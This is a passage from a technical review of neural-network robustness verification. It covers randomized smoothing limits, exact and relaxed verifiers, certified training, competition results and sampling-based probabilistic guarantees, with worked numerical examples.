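
where q is the probability of the runner-up. If the top class has p = 0.45 and the runner-up has q = 0.20, this radius is 0.36σ, but the usual procedure abstains. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) makes the same point and adds that the difference matters most for large σ, where the probabilities spread over many classes. The price is that one then needs a valid upper bound on q as well.

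Prediction also requires sampling, and the procedure abstains when the two most frequent classes are too close to separate at the chosen α. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues found that it abstained on 12 per cent of inputs with 100 noisy copies, 4 per cent with 1,000 and 1 per cent with 10,000. An attacker can raise these rates with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which may bring the top class's probability down to just over one half. The procedure then usually abstains, even though the smoothed classifier's true prediction has not changed. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class keeps a clear lead. A system that must always give an answer, such as a car's steering, would need this stricter certificate or a safe fallback.

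### A ceiling set by the number of samples

Suppose the base classifier returns the same class everywhere. The smoothed classifier is then robust at any distance, and all N noisy copies agree. But N agreeing copies are also quite likely if p is slightly below 1, so the Clopper–Pearson bound stops at α^(1/N). No input can have a certified radius above

σ·Φ⁻¹(α^(1/N)).

With α = 0.001, this ceiling is 1.50σ for 100 samples, 2.46σ for 1,000, 3.20σ for 10,000 and 3.81σ for 100,000. Reaching 5σ would take about 24 million samples, all assigned to the same class.

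With σ = 0.25 and the usual 100,000 samples, the largest radius that can be certified is 0.95. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, compared seven ways of training the base classifier on CIFAR-10. At σ = 0.25, certified accuracy ranged from 32.4 to 48.3 per cent at radius 0.75 and was zero for all seven at radius 1.00. The drop to zero results from the limited number of samples and would occur even for a perfect classifier.

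The ceiling also limits what a smaller σ can achieve on the small network. The theoretical radius there approaches 1.25 as σ shrinks, but with σ = 0.1 and 100,000 samples, no certificate can exceed 0.38. The user has to choose σ for the desired radius, since a small σ lowers the ceiling and a large one lowers accuracy. The number of samples also differs between papers. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), which certifies pretrained classifiers by placing a denoiser in front of them, used 10,000 samples per input because of limited computing power and notes that more would have improved all its results.

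Part of the problem is the confidence bound itself. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) shows that the Clopper–Pearson bound is stricter than necessary. If p is above the ceiling value, the bound is always correct, although an error rate of α would be acceptable. His version uses a random number to make the error rate exactly α, which gives strictly stronger certificates, mostly for inputs with p close to 1.

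### The network that the certificate leaves out

The theorem applies to the smoothed classifier, a fact often left out of comparisons with other verifiers. Bound propagation certifies the network the user already has, whereas smoothing certifies a classifier that exists only if the user adds noise and counts predictions for every input, which takes at least a hundred runs of the network per answer. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) distinguishes the smoothing noise, which is part of the classifier at test time, from further noise that an analyst may use only to learn more about the base classifier.

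If an engineer certifies with noise but deploys the original network without it, the deployed network may not be robust at the certified radius, even though the certificate is valid for the smoothed classifier. For example, the small network predicts the other class at the input (2, 0). With σ = 1, noisy copies of this input fall in that class with probability 0.794, so the certified radius is 0.82. The point (1.2, 0) is 0.8 away, inside the certified ball. As the theorem requires, the smoothed classifier still predicts the other class there, with a probability of about 0.516. But the original network has a margin of 2.5 − 1.2 − 1.2 = 0.1 at this point, so its prediction has changed.

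The gap can be much larger. Suppose the small network also misclassified every point in a disc of radius 0.01 around (0.1, 0). Noise with σ = 1 around (0, 0) would land in the disc about once in 20,000 draws, so p would barely change and the certified radius would remain 1.11. Without noise, an attacker would need to move the input by only 0.09. Adversarial examples in real networks are often similar, in that they are easy to find by following the gradient but rare under random noise. An engineer who leaves out the noise therefore loses protection against the attacks that the certificate was supposed to exclude.

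A certificate for the base network doesn't carry over to the smoothed classifier either. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) suggests that a deterministic bound for the base network is also a lower bound for the smoothed one, because all noisy copies would share the same prediction. This holds only if the noisy copies stay inside the certified ball. Gaussian noise is unbounded, and on CIFAR-10, with 3,072 input values and σ = 0.25, its typical ℓ2 length is about 14. The point (1.2, 0) is again a counterexample. It lies within the base network's robust radius of 1.25 around (0, 0), but the smoothed classifier with σ = 1 changes its prediction there.

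In practice, the base network usually also differs from the user's original network. A network trained without noisy images tends to misclassify them, so smoothing it lowers ordinary accuracy considerably. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (2023) describes the usual remedy, retraining the base network on noisy data. Comparisons of certified accuracy therefore reflect the quality of both the certificate and the network. Cohen and colleagues compared a smoothed 110-layer network with a much smaller network that Wong and colleagues had trained for a deterministic certificate, and the smoothed network had higher certified accuracy at every radius. When they smoothed a network with the same small architecture, it still had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. The training still differed, so the result favours smoothing as a complete method for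 producing a robust classifier, but it doesn't show that sampling gives tighter bounds than a deterministic verifier on a given network.

### Why the average radius misleads

Many publications on smoothing summarise a classifier by its average certified radius, which is the mean of the certified radii over a test set, with zero for every misclassified input. Sun and colleagues reviewed 13 conference publications on general smoothing methods from 2020 to 2024. Ten of them customised the model and claimed the best results so far. Seven of those ten based the claim on this average alone and did not improve certified accuracy at every radius.

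Their first objection is that a useless classifier can have a high average certified radius. For example, with two equally common classes and σ = 1, a classifier that always returns the first class has p = 1 for the correct class on half the inputs and fails on the rest. Another classifier has p = 0.9 for the correct class on every input. With 50 samples per input, the useless classifier has the larger average radius, 0.565 against 0.544. With 100 samples it has the smaller one, 0.750 against 0.756, and with 200 it has the larger one again, 0.913 against 0.909. It stays ahead with more samples because its radius is limited only by the largest value the samples can certify.

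The second objection is that Φ⁻¹ rises steeply near p = 1, so a training method can improve the average radius by neglecting hard inputs. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 on an easy input adds about as much radius as raising it from 0 to 0.76 on a hard one. To test this, Sun and colleagues started from ordinary training with Gaussian noise, discarded hard inputs, repeated easy ones more often and searched for noise that still fooled the network on the remaining inputs. The table compares their CIFAR-10 results with those of CAT-RS, the previous method with the highest average.

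| σ | Training of the base network | Average certified radius | Certified accuracy at radius 0 | at 0.5 | at 1.0 | at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Gaussian noise | 0.562 | 68.7% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 0% |
| 0.5 | CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 0% |
| 0.5 | easy inputs only | 0.760 | 59.3% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 0% |
| 1.0 | Gaussian noise | 0.534 | 51.5% | 36.5% | 23.8% | 6.0% |
| 1.0 | CAT-RS | 0.815 | 43.2% | 37.2% | 31.0% | 19.3% |
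| 1.0 | easy inputs only | 0.844 | 42.0% | 36.5% | 31.1% | 20.6% |

Training on easy inputs gives the highest average at both noise levels but the lowest accuracy at radius 0, almost ten percentage points below plain Gaussian training. On ImageNet, the same recipe reproduced 85 to 97 per cent of the best earlier methods' gain over Gaussian training. This is strong evidence against using the average to measure progress. It is weaker evidence against the methods themselves, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge, because they do improve accuracy at large radii. They help a lot at a radius of 2.0 but may do worse than Gaussian training at 0.25.

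They recommend reporting, for each radius, the best certified accuracy over all values of σ. For comparisons across sample budgets, they recommend reporting the whole distribution of p over the test set. The certified accuracies can be computed from this distribution because, as *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) notes, certified accuracy at radius r is the share of inputs whose correct class has a p above Φ(r/σ).

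### Certifying with fewer samples

The usual 100,000 runs per input are often unnecessary. Seferis and colleagues approximate the expected radius with N samples as

σ·Φ⁻¹( p − z·√(p(1 − p)/N) ),

where z is about 3.09 for α = 0.001. For the small network with σ = 1, reducing N from 100,000 to 1,000 lowers the radius from 1.10 to 0.97, a loss of 12 per cent. Seferis and colleagues report a typical loss of about 20 per cent for one or two orders of magnitude fewer samples. Inputs on which all noisy copies agree lose more, because the ceiling falls by 35 per cent when N drops from 100,000 to 1,000.

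Voráček saves samples by testing only whether an input is robust at one fixed radius r, which requires knowing only whether p is above Φ(r/σ). If r = 0.5, σ = 1 and p = 0.95, the threshold is 0.69, and a few samples are enough to decide. It is harder to know when to stop sampling, because checking the bound after every sample and stopping at the first favourable result gives many chances to be wrong, so the total error probability exceeds α.

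One of his solutions checks only after 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on samples, and allows an error probability of α/2 at the first check, α/6 at the second, α/12 at the third, and so on, so the total never exceeds α however long sampling continues. The other solution uses an imaginary gambler who bets on each outcome at odds that would be fair if p were exactly at the threshold. If the odds are fair, the gambler has at most one chance in 1,000 of ever multiplying the initial stake by 1,000. If that happens, the threshold value can be ruled out at α = 0.001.

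On CIFAR-10, the betting method needed an average of 531 samples to decide whether to certify radius 0.5 and 2,130 for radius 2. An earlier adaptive method by Horváth and colleagues needed 1,976 and 4,623. The betting method saves samples because it only decides whether to certify a given radius, instead of estimating p. A second experiment confirms this, since estimating p to within 0.01 with the same method still took almost 200,000 samples per input.

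Other researchers try to avoid most of the sampling. *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024) predicts the radius with a trained model. For 19 to 23 per cent of test examples, the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one, by roughly 30 per cent on average. Some of these predictions may still be correct because the sampled radius is conservative, but nothing guarantees it. *RRISE* (2026) trains a model to predict the class probabilities, then lowers the predictions in a calibration step to compensate for such errors. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the sampling with an analytic calculation. It reports that certification takes nearly ten times less computation, requires no noisy training data and keeps the formal guarantee.

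The method in *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (Zargarbashi and Bojchevski, 2025) needs only about 150 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 image, compared with about 10,000 for earlier methods for the same task. It returns a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability over random inputs, even under attack. It does not certify a radius for an individual prediction, so its 150 samples cannot replace the 100,000 that Cohen and colleagues use for that purpose.

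## Lower bounds and exact worst-case answers

Bound propagation and exact search both assess how the user's existing network behaves on the worst input in the perturbation set. Bound propagation returns a lower bound on the smallest margin, while exact search returns the smallest margin itself, or at least its sign, which is all a certificate needs. A positive lower bound gives a certificate as strong as one from an exact method, so the two methods differ in what they can certify only when the bound is zero or negative.

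### What "not certified" means

A rejection by a complete verifier means that a counterexample exists, while a rejection by an incomplete one may only reflect a loose bound. But a complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, and when it times out, the user is as uncertain as after a rejection by an incomplete verifier.

An attack can narrow the uncertainty by giving a lower bound on the worst case. The table shows the results of three methods on four inputs to the small network at ε = 1, all with the same true label. The attack is the weak one that changes only x2.

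| Input | Linear lower bound | True smallest margin | Smallest margin the attack finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−2, 0) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| (0.5, 0) | −1.25 | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| (2, 0) | −3.5 | −3.5 | −1.5 |

Counting the positive entries in each column gives a certified accuracy of 25 per cent, a true robust accuracy of 50 per cent and an attacked accuracy of 75 per cent. Certified accuracy is never above true robust accuracy, and attacked accuracy is never below it, because a sound verifier certifies only robust inputs and an attack never succeeds on one. In *Cascading Robustness Verification*, Maleki and Adibi (2026) treat certified and attacked accuracy as the ends of an interval that contains the true robust accuracy, and try to shrink it. They call a robust input that the verifier fails to certify a false negative. The verifier's output alone is not enough to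 count false negatives, because the bound is negative both at (0, 0), which is robust, and at (0.5, 0), which is not.

An attack that also moves x1 would find the misclassified point (1.5, 0) and lower the attacked accuracy to 50 per cent. Branch and bound would raise the certified accuracy to 50 per cent, so the two bounds would be equal. Radii can be bounded in the same way. Around (0, 0), linear bounds certify every ε below 0.833, and the weak attack finds no misclassified point until ε exceeds 2.5. The true radius, 1.25, lies between these values.

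### Why exact answers are hard to compute

Exact verification is NP-complete, so a method that always solved it quickly, meaning in time polynomial in the size of the problem, would let us solve every problem in NP quickly. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution quickly, and P is the class of those one can also solve quickly. Such a method would therefore show that P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

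A benchmark in the 2026 competition, SAT ReLU, shows where the difficulty comes from. As Ladner and colleagues describe it, the benchmark turns logical formulas into networks with one hidden layer. A formula with v true-or-false variables and c clauses becomes a network with v inputs and c + 2v hidden neurons. A simplified version works as follows, with 0 for false and 1 for true:

- For a clause such as "a or b or not d", one neuron computes ReLU(d − a − b). This is 1 if the clause is false and 0 if it is true.
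- For each variable a, two neurons compute ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1). This is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1, and positive in between.

The margin is the sum of the clause and variable terms, minus 0.5. The ℓ∞ ball is centred at the point where every input is 0.5 and has ε = 0.5, so each input can take any value from 0 to 1. If some assignment satisfies the formula, every term is zero there and the margin is −0.5. If no assignment does, the margin is at least 0.5 everywhere, because each assignment makes some clause false, and that clause contributes 1. Moving a total distance t from the nearest assignment lowers that contribution by at most t and raises the variable terms by t. A verifier that decides whether this network is robust therefore also decides whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

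Approximating the radius is also hard. Li and colleagues report that no polynomial-time method can guarantee a constant fraction of the true radius unless P = NP. The network above shows why once it has a few extra neurons that treat inputs below 0 as 0 and inputs above 1 as 1. If the formula has a solution, the prediction changes within a distance of 0.5. If it has none, the prediction never changes, so the true radius is unlimited. A sound polynomial-time method that always certified at least a tenth of the true radius would therefore certify ε = 0.5 exactly when the formula has no solution, which would solve the logical problem in polynomial time. The same argument works for any other constant fraction.

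These results concern the worst case over all networks, so particular networks, and even whole families of them, may still be easy to verify. In 2026, four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, which had formulas of up to 100 variables and an average time limit of about 100 seconds. Having few inputs also helps. In a network with two inputs and one hidden layer of 300 neurons, each neuron switches on or off along a straight line. The 300 lines divide the plane into at most 45,151 regions, so almost none of the 2^300 conceivable on-off patterns occur.

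The ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, have 300 neurons and five inputs. Verifying them originally took between seconds and days per property, and some runs never finished. In 2026, three tools settled all 186 properties with a limit of 116 seconds per property. It is now realistic to expect exact answers for networks of this kind.

### How tight a relaxation can be

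For larger networks, users depend on relaxations, and some of these are tighter than others. Li and colleagues rank them from loosest to tightest:

1. general Lipschitz bounds
2. intervals
3. zonotopes
4. linear bounds such as CROWN
5. linear programming
6. semidefinite programming
7. relaxations of several neurons together

The ranking is based partly on theorems and partly on benchmark results. The order of zonotopes, linear bounds and linear programming assumes that all three start from the same ranges for the hidden neurons. The ranking may not hold for individual networks. For example, a poorly chosen slope can make CROWN looser than intervals, and the Lipschitz bound for ℓ2 changes was exact on the small network.

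Salman and colleagues proved in 2019 that methods which relax each ReLU separately by linear inequalities can't be tighter than the linear program that uses the best such relaxation for every neuron. Better slopes or more computing time can't get such a method past this limit. Li and colleagues call it the convex barrier and report that the linear program usually certifies a radius 1.5 to 5 times smaller than a complete verifier does. They also report that solving the linear program can take hours or days for one input to a typical CIFAR-10 network. On the small network, the linear program certifies up to 0.833 and the true radius is 1.25, which is exactly 1.5 times larger.

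The barrier has a premise that later researchers dropped: the relaxation links a neuron's output only to z, the single number that enters its ReLU. On the small network, the outputs are y1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and y2 = ReLU(x1 − x2). Because x1 is at most ε and x2 lies between −ε and ε,

y1 ≤ ε + x2 and y2 ≤ ε − x2.

Both inequalities hold whether the neuron is active or not. Adding them gives y1 + y2 ≤ 2ε, so the margin is at least 2.5 − 2ε, and this bound is exact. The barrier does not apply to these inequalities because they use x2 as well as x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues developed this idea for general networks. Singh and colleagues instead relax small groups of neurons jointly, which on the small network would give y1 + y2 ≤ 2ε as a single constraint.

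The tightest relaxation over several inputs can need exponentially many constraints, so practical methods keep only those that seem useful. PRIMA, for example, relaxes fewer than five neurons at a time, and GCP-CROWN takes constraints from a mixed-integer solver and adds them to bound propagation. The 2026 version of α,β-CROWN includes GCP-CROWN. Semidefinite programming also avoids the barrier, but Li and colleagues found that it took hours for networks of about a thousand neurons. SDP-CROWN, a newer hybrid, builds semidefinite constraints into linear bound propagation to reduce the running time.

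### What simple bounds achieved in 2026

SuperSimple, a deliberately basic competition entry that runs an attack and then computes linear bounds, gives a rough measure of how much bounding alone can prove. On the competition's main (regular) track, it proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. The comparison isn't controlled, because only α,β-CROWN ran on a machine with a GPU, and Ladner and colleagues count 17 benchmarks for SuperSimple and 24 for α,β-CROWN. On the 16 benchmarks whose result tables include SuperSimple, α,β-CROWN proved 1,607 properties, so SuperSimple still proved only about a third as many.

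The ratio varies widely between benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Instances | Proved by SuperSimple | Proved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 150 | 120 | 121 |
| Classifier under simulated image distortions | 72 | 53 | 64 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 54 | 139 |
| Sentence classifiers | 1,080 | 161 | 418 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 200 | 0 | 127 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 200 | 0 | 139 |

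The two zeros partly reflect how the benchmarks were filtered. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, had removed every image that plain CROWN could already verify. SuperSimple also tries the tuned slopes of α-CROWN, which the filter didn't use, so the zeros show that tuning alone was not enough for the remaining images. They don't measure how often simple bounds work on ordinary CIFAR-100 images. On the malware benchmark, by contrast, splitting added just one proof to those found with simple bounds.

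SuperSimple came much closer to α,β-CROWN on counterexamples, finding 1,007 against 1,182. But each tool found 662 of these on the sentence classifiers. On the other benchmarks combined, SuperSimple found 345 and α,β-CROWN found 520, which is still a smaller gap than for proofs. The more elaborate search helps most with proofs because a proof has to cover the whole set of inputs, while a counterexample requires only one bad input.

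### Training a network to be certifiable

One can also train the network so that loose bounds are enough to certify it. Training lowers a loss, which grows as the margin shrinks. Ideally, robust training would lower the loss at the worst input in the perturbation set, but computing that loss is as hard as verification.

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) describes two substitutes for the exact worst-case loss in training. Adversarial training uses the loss at an input found by an attack, which is at most the worst-case loss. The resulting networks resist similar attacks well, but verifiers usually can't certify them in a reasonable time. Certified training computes the loss from a guaranteed lower bound on the margin, so the result is at least the worst-case loss. Training then favours weights for which the bound itself is high. Surprisingly,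 the loosest relaxation, interval bounds, works best. De Palma attributes this to the bounds' relative smoothness and continuity, which make them easier to optimise.

Networks trained purely on interval bounds are easy to verify but misclassify many ordinary inputs. More recent methods mix both approaches. One of them, CC-IBP, computes the loss from

(1 − w)·(margin under attack) + w·(interval bound),

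where the weight w lies between 0 and 1. On the small network at (0, 0) with ε = 1, the weak attack finds a margin of 1.5 and the interval bound is −1.5. A weight of 1/3 gives 0.5, which happens to be the true smallest margin. In a real network nobody knows that value, so w is a setting to tune. A small w keeps more accuracy but leaves more work for branch and bound after training.

The loss of accuracy from certified training remains large. Konstantin Kaulen's six classifiers, trained with a related mixed method, illustrate this. His standard CIFAR-10 network for ε = 2/255 classifies 83.54 per cent of the test images correctly. The same architecture trained for ε = 8/255 reaches only 57.19 per cent, with a certified accuracy of 35.49 per cent. On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, accuracy at ε = 1/255 is 41.21 per cent and certified accuracy is 27.81 per cent.

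De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by using an adversarially trained network of the same architecture as a teacher. During certified training, an extra loss term keeps the internal features of the network being trained, the student, close to the teacher's, using the same mixture of attacked values and interval bounds. He reports that this significantly improves the trade-off between accuracy and certified robustness. The students have much higher certified robustness than their teacher, but they are still less accurate than adversarially trained networks.

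Exact verification can also be slow on networks trained for certifiability. Of Kaulen's 60,000 checks on the six networks, 2,994 (about 5 per cent) timed out after 1,000 seconds. He built a competition benchmark from these checks by drawing 60 properties: 18 that had timed out, 18 that had taken between 100 and 1,000 seconds, and 24 easier ones. With an average limit of six minutes per property, α,β-CROWN settled 38 and Vibecheck 33, and no other tool settled more than 20. SuperSimple found 11 counterexamples, as many as α,β-CROWN, but did not prove any properties.

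Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, argue that training research should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of gaining a few more certificates through longer time limits. This is a strong argument because a certified accuracy that depends on 1,000 seconds per image is hard for others to reproduce or for an engineer to recompute after every change to the network. They also tuned older and newer methods systematically across the whole trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Early methods such as plain interval training performed substantially better than earlier publications had reported, and progress at larger radii had stalled. Some of the published improvement therefore probably comes from comparison with poorly tuned baselines.

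### Cheap verifiers before costly ones

If several sound verifiers examine the same input, a certificate from any one of them is enough. Maleki and Adibi therefore build a cascade. The verifier that needs the least computation runs on every input, and one that needs more runs only on the inputs the first could not certify. Several complete tools work similarly. NNV, which placed fifth on the regular track in 2026, first searches for counterexamples, then tries two relaxations of increasing precision, and starts exact analysis only if both fail.

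Maleki and Adibi combined a linear-programming verifier with a semidefinite one in a cascade and tested it on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The linear verifier alone certified 14 per cent of the inputs, and the semidefinite verifier alone certified 22 per cent in 156 minutes. The cascade certified 36 per cent in 72 minutes. At most 48 per cent of the inputs could be robust, because attacks succeeded on the rest.

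A gain from 22 to 36 per cent is odd if the second verifier is simply tighter than the first, since it should then certify everything the first does. The first verifier's 14 per cent and the second's 22 add up to exactly 36, which implies that practically no input was certified by both. Maleki and Adibi explain that the semidefinite solver often failed to converge, and that the network had been trained with a different semidefinite bound. The times fit this explanation. If every input took equally long, skipping 14 per cent of them would save about 22 minutes, but the cascade saved 84. The skipped inputs were probably slow ones on which the solver was failing. The experiment is good evidence for using several verifiers, but its time saving may not carry over to a slow verifier that works reliably.

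They apply the same idea inside the slower verifier. Their stepwise version adds constraints to the relaxation a few at a time and stops as soon as the bound certifies the input. A faster variant drops the constraints that barely affect the bound. They report time savings of up to about 90 per cent. But a cascade of incomplete verifiers is still incomplete. In the MNIST example, the inputs between the bounds of 36 and 48 per cent remain undecided, and only a complete verifier or a better attack could settle them.

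### From one radius to a distribution

Certified accuracy at one ε does not show how far each input is from failure. Bosman, Berger and colleagues, in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, therefore measure the critical ε of every correctly classified input, which is the largest perturbation size at which the prediction is still provably right. For the four inputs in the first table, the true values are 2.25 at (−2, 0), 1.25 at (0, 0) and 0.75 at (0.5, 0), and the network misclassifies (2, 0) even without a perturbation. These values give the robust accuracy at any size: 75 per cent at ε = 0.5, 50 per cent at ε = 1 and 25 per cent at ε = 2. A second network with critical values of 1.01, 1.01 and 0.1 would also have 50 per cent robust accuracy at ε = 1, but with much smaller margins.

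Finding a critical ε takes a series of exact checks. Robustness at one perturbation size implies robustness at all smaller sizes, so a binary search can halve the remaining range with every answer. Bosman and colleagues check several sizes in parallel because some checks take far longer than others. Suppose they test 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 together and the verifier first proves robustness at 0.2. They can then stop the unneeded check at 0.1 and start another between 0.2 and 0.3. If a check times out, the critical value is known only to within a range.

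For 11 of 12 widely used MNIST networks, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test supported a log-normal distribution of critical values, meaning that their logarithms form a bell curve. If this held in general, measuring a few inputs would allow an estimate for all the others. But the test is least sensitive at the extremes of a distribution, and inputs with very small critical values matter most for safety. The pattern also failed for most of the adversarially trained networks. Other findings from the 12 networks are more directly useful. The distributions of critical values for training and test images did not differ significantly, and an image that was easy to perturb for one network tended to be easy for others too, though with clear exceptions.

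Adversarial training improved the distributions in most cases but generally made verification require more computation. For some networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, exact checks required too much computation to give reliable distributions. Measuring a critical value exactly requires an exact check at every search step, so the method works best on networks where a single check is already easy.

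## Certain, high-confidence and average-case guarantees

When an exact check takes too long, a user can settle for less than a proof. There are two quite different ways to do so, and writers call both of them "probabilistic". It helps to keep three claims apart:

- A proof: margin(x) > 0 for every x in the perturbation set.
- A high-confidence certificate: margin(x) > 0 for every x in the set, according to a procedure that uses random draws and issues a false certificate with probability at most δ.
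- A violation-rate bound: a random x from the set, under a stated distribution, has margin(x) ≤ 0 with probability at most κ.

Randomized smoothing gives high-confidence certificates for the smoothed classifier. Unless the noise draws were unlucky, no point in the ball changes the prediction, not even one chosen by an attacker. A violation-rate bound allows some failures even when it holds. It is useful to an engineer who wants to know how often random disturbances cause errors, but it doesn't rule out an attack.

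Most violation-rate bounds also come from samples, so they contain both kinds of probability: the rate is at most κ, with confidence 1 − δ. Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline*, call this "probably approximately correct" (PAC) verification. They list "probabilistic verification" separately, for methods that bound the rate by analysing the inside of the network, but they also call their own sampling method probabilistic. Marzari and colleagues use "probabilistic" for smoothing as well. A reader therefore has to check whether the missing one per cent in a "99 per cent guarantee" is the chance that the certificate is false or the share of the set on which the network fails.

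A proof of robustness on a set implies a violation rate of zero under every distribution on that set. In the terms of *Data-Driven Certification of Neural Networks with Random Input Noise* (2020), the worst-case robustness level is a lower bound on the probabilistic level, and the two are equal when the tolerated violation rate is zero. On the small network, they are also close when the tolerated rate is low. With uniform sampling from the square, the violation rate is zero up to ε = 1.25, 0.4 per cent at 1.26 and 9 per cent at 1.5. Tolerating a rate of one per cent raises the radius only from 1.25 to 1.275. But the small network has two inputs, and the two levels are no longer close in higher dimensions.

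### What 100,000 clean samples prove

Suppose the violation rate is κ. Then N independent samples all pass with probability (1 − κ)^N. If N samples have all passed, one can rule out, with confidence 1 − δ, every κ for which this probability is below δ. What remains is

κ ≤ 1 − δ^(1/N) ≈ ln(1/δ)/N.

With 100,000 samples and 99.9 per cent confidence, the bound is 6.9/100,000, or about 7 × 10⁻⁵. It does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs.

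The same arithmetic limits the radius that smoothing can certify, because 100,000 noisy copies can establish a p of at most 1 − 7 × 10⁻⁵. The smoothed classifier's class probabilities change slowly as the input moves, so smoothing can support a claim about every nearby point. Sampling the original network supports only a claim about the proportion of nearby points, because that network's predictions can change abruptly.

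A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so the ℓ∞ ball around it is a box with 3,072 dimensions. The corner where every coordinate is in the upper half of its range takes up 2⁻³⁰⁷² of the box's volume, or about 10⁻⁹²⁵. If a network fails everywhere in that corner and nowhere else, no feasible number of random samples will reveal the failure. But an attacker who knows which corner it is can reach it in one step by raising every coordinate.

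Such a network may look contrived, but ordinary linear classifiers behave in much the same way. Take

margin = 320 − (x1 + x2 + … + x3072),

where each coordinate lies between −1 and 1. For uniform random points, the sum has a standard deviation of 32, so a failure lies ten standard deviations away and fewer than one point in 10²¹ fails. Yet raising every coordinate by 0.105 changes the prediction. The true ℓ∞ radius is 0.104, while the violation rate stays below one in 1,000 up to a radius of about 3.2, which is 31 times larger. Random changes mostly cancel in the sum, whereas an attacker's changes all point the same way.

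### PROVERO and its sequential test

The zero-failure formula no longer applies once a sample fails. Baluta, Chua and colleagues (2020), in *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks*, built a tool called PROVERO that tests more generally whether the violation rate is below a threshold θ. The user also sets a tolerance η and an error probability δ. PROVERO returns "Yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the rate is at most θ, and "No" with at least the same probability if the rate is above θ + η. There is no guarantee for rates between those two values.

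Estimating the rate to within η/2 takes 12·ln(1/δ)/η² samples, which is over 55 million for η = 0.001 and δ = 0.01. PROVERO saves samples by running easier tests first. It tests whether the rate lies far below θ, then whether it lies far above θ + η, and halves the distance to the threshold after each inconclusive round. Each round gets an equal share of δ, so the total error probability is at most δ. With θ = 0.1 and a true rate of 0.3, PROVERO needs 4,246 samples to return "No". Only rates very close to the threshold require about as many samples as plain estimation.

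Baluta and colleagues tested PROVERO, which samples uniformly from the perturbation set, on 38 networks. On 33 MNIST networks, it returned a verdict within ten minutes in more than 95 per cent of cases. On five ImageNet networks with 15 to 50 million hidden units, it returned a verdict in more than 98 per cent of cases, with a limit of 2,000 seconds per image. ERAN, a leading verifier of the time, timed out on all five ImageNet networks, and its zonotope analysis was inconclusive for over half the MNIST inputs at perturbation sizes above 0.05. However, PROVERO checks a more tolerant property than ERAN does, so the comparison measures how much easier that property is to check.

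PROVERO reliably returns "No" only when the failure rate is above θ + η, so a "Yes" supports only the claim that the rate is at most θ + η. In one MNIST setting, θ was 0.0001 and η was 0.001, so a "Yes" meant a rate of at most 0.0011, eleven times θ. Runs in this setting used 80,424 samples on average. If that many samples all pass, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound of 5.7 × 10⁻⁵ at the same 99 per cent confidence, which is a much stronger guarantee.

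Baluta and colleagues also propose a measure called adversarial hardness, the largest perturbation size at which PROVERO still finds a rate below 0.001. Across 25 images per network, it correlated strongly with the smallest perturbation that a gradient attack needed (0.86 on average over all networks). They conclude that hardness can help to compare the robustness of two networks, but the correlation doesn't support this because it compares images within one network. The linear classifier above has about three times the hardness of a classifier with the margin 1 − x1 (3.2 versus 1.002), but only about a tenth of its true radius (0.104 versus 1).

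### Linear bounds from sampled ranges

PT-LiRPA, a method by Marzari and colleagues, uses sampling inside a verifier. CROWN's lines depend on the range of values that can enter each neuron, and they are looser when that range is overestimated. PT-LiRPA runs random inputs from the perturbation set through the network and uses the lowest and highest values observed at each neuron as its range. These ranges are never wider than the true ones, so the lines are usually tighter, but the lines may be wrong for inputs that the sample missed.

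They prove two guarantees of different kinds. One is a violation-rate bound: with probability ψ over the samples, the final linear bound holds for at least a share R of the perturbation set. For m neurons, each neuron needs

ln(1 − ψ^(1/m)) / ln(1 − (1 − R)/m)

samples. For 2,048 neurons and ψ = 0.99, the 350,000 samples that they use in most experiments give R of only about 93 per cent. Reaching 99.9 per cent would take about 25 million per neuron.

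The other guarantee covers every input in the set, so it is a high-confidence certificate. It widens each sampled range by

gap / ((1 − p)^(−a) − 1),

where the gap is the distance between the two most extreme samples, and a describes how the samples thin out towards the end of the range. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, then gives each range an error probability of at most 2p, and all m ranges together at most 2mp. The probability is again over the samples. But the theory assumes that the tail has a certain shape, which holds only in the limit of many samples, and no formula gives the number that is enough.

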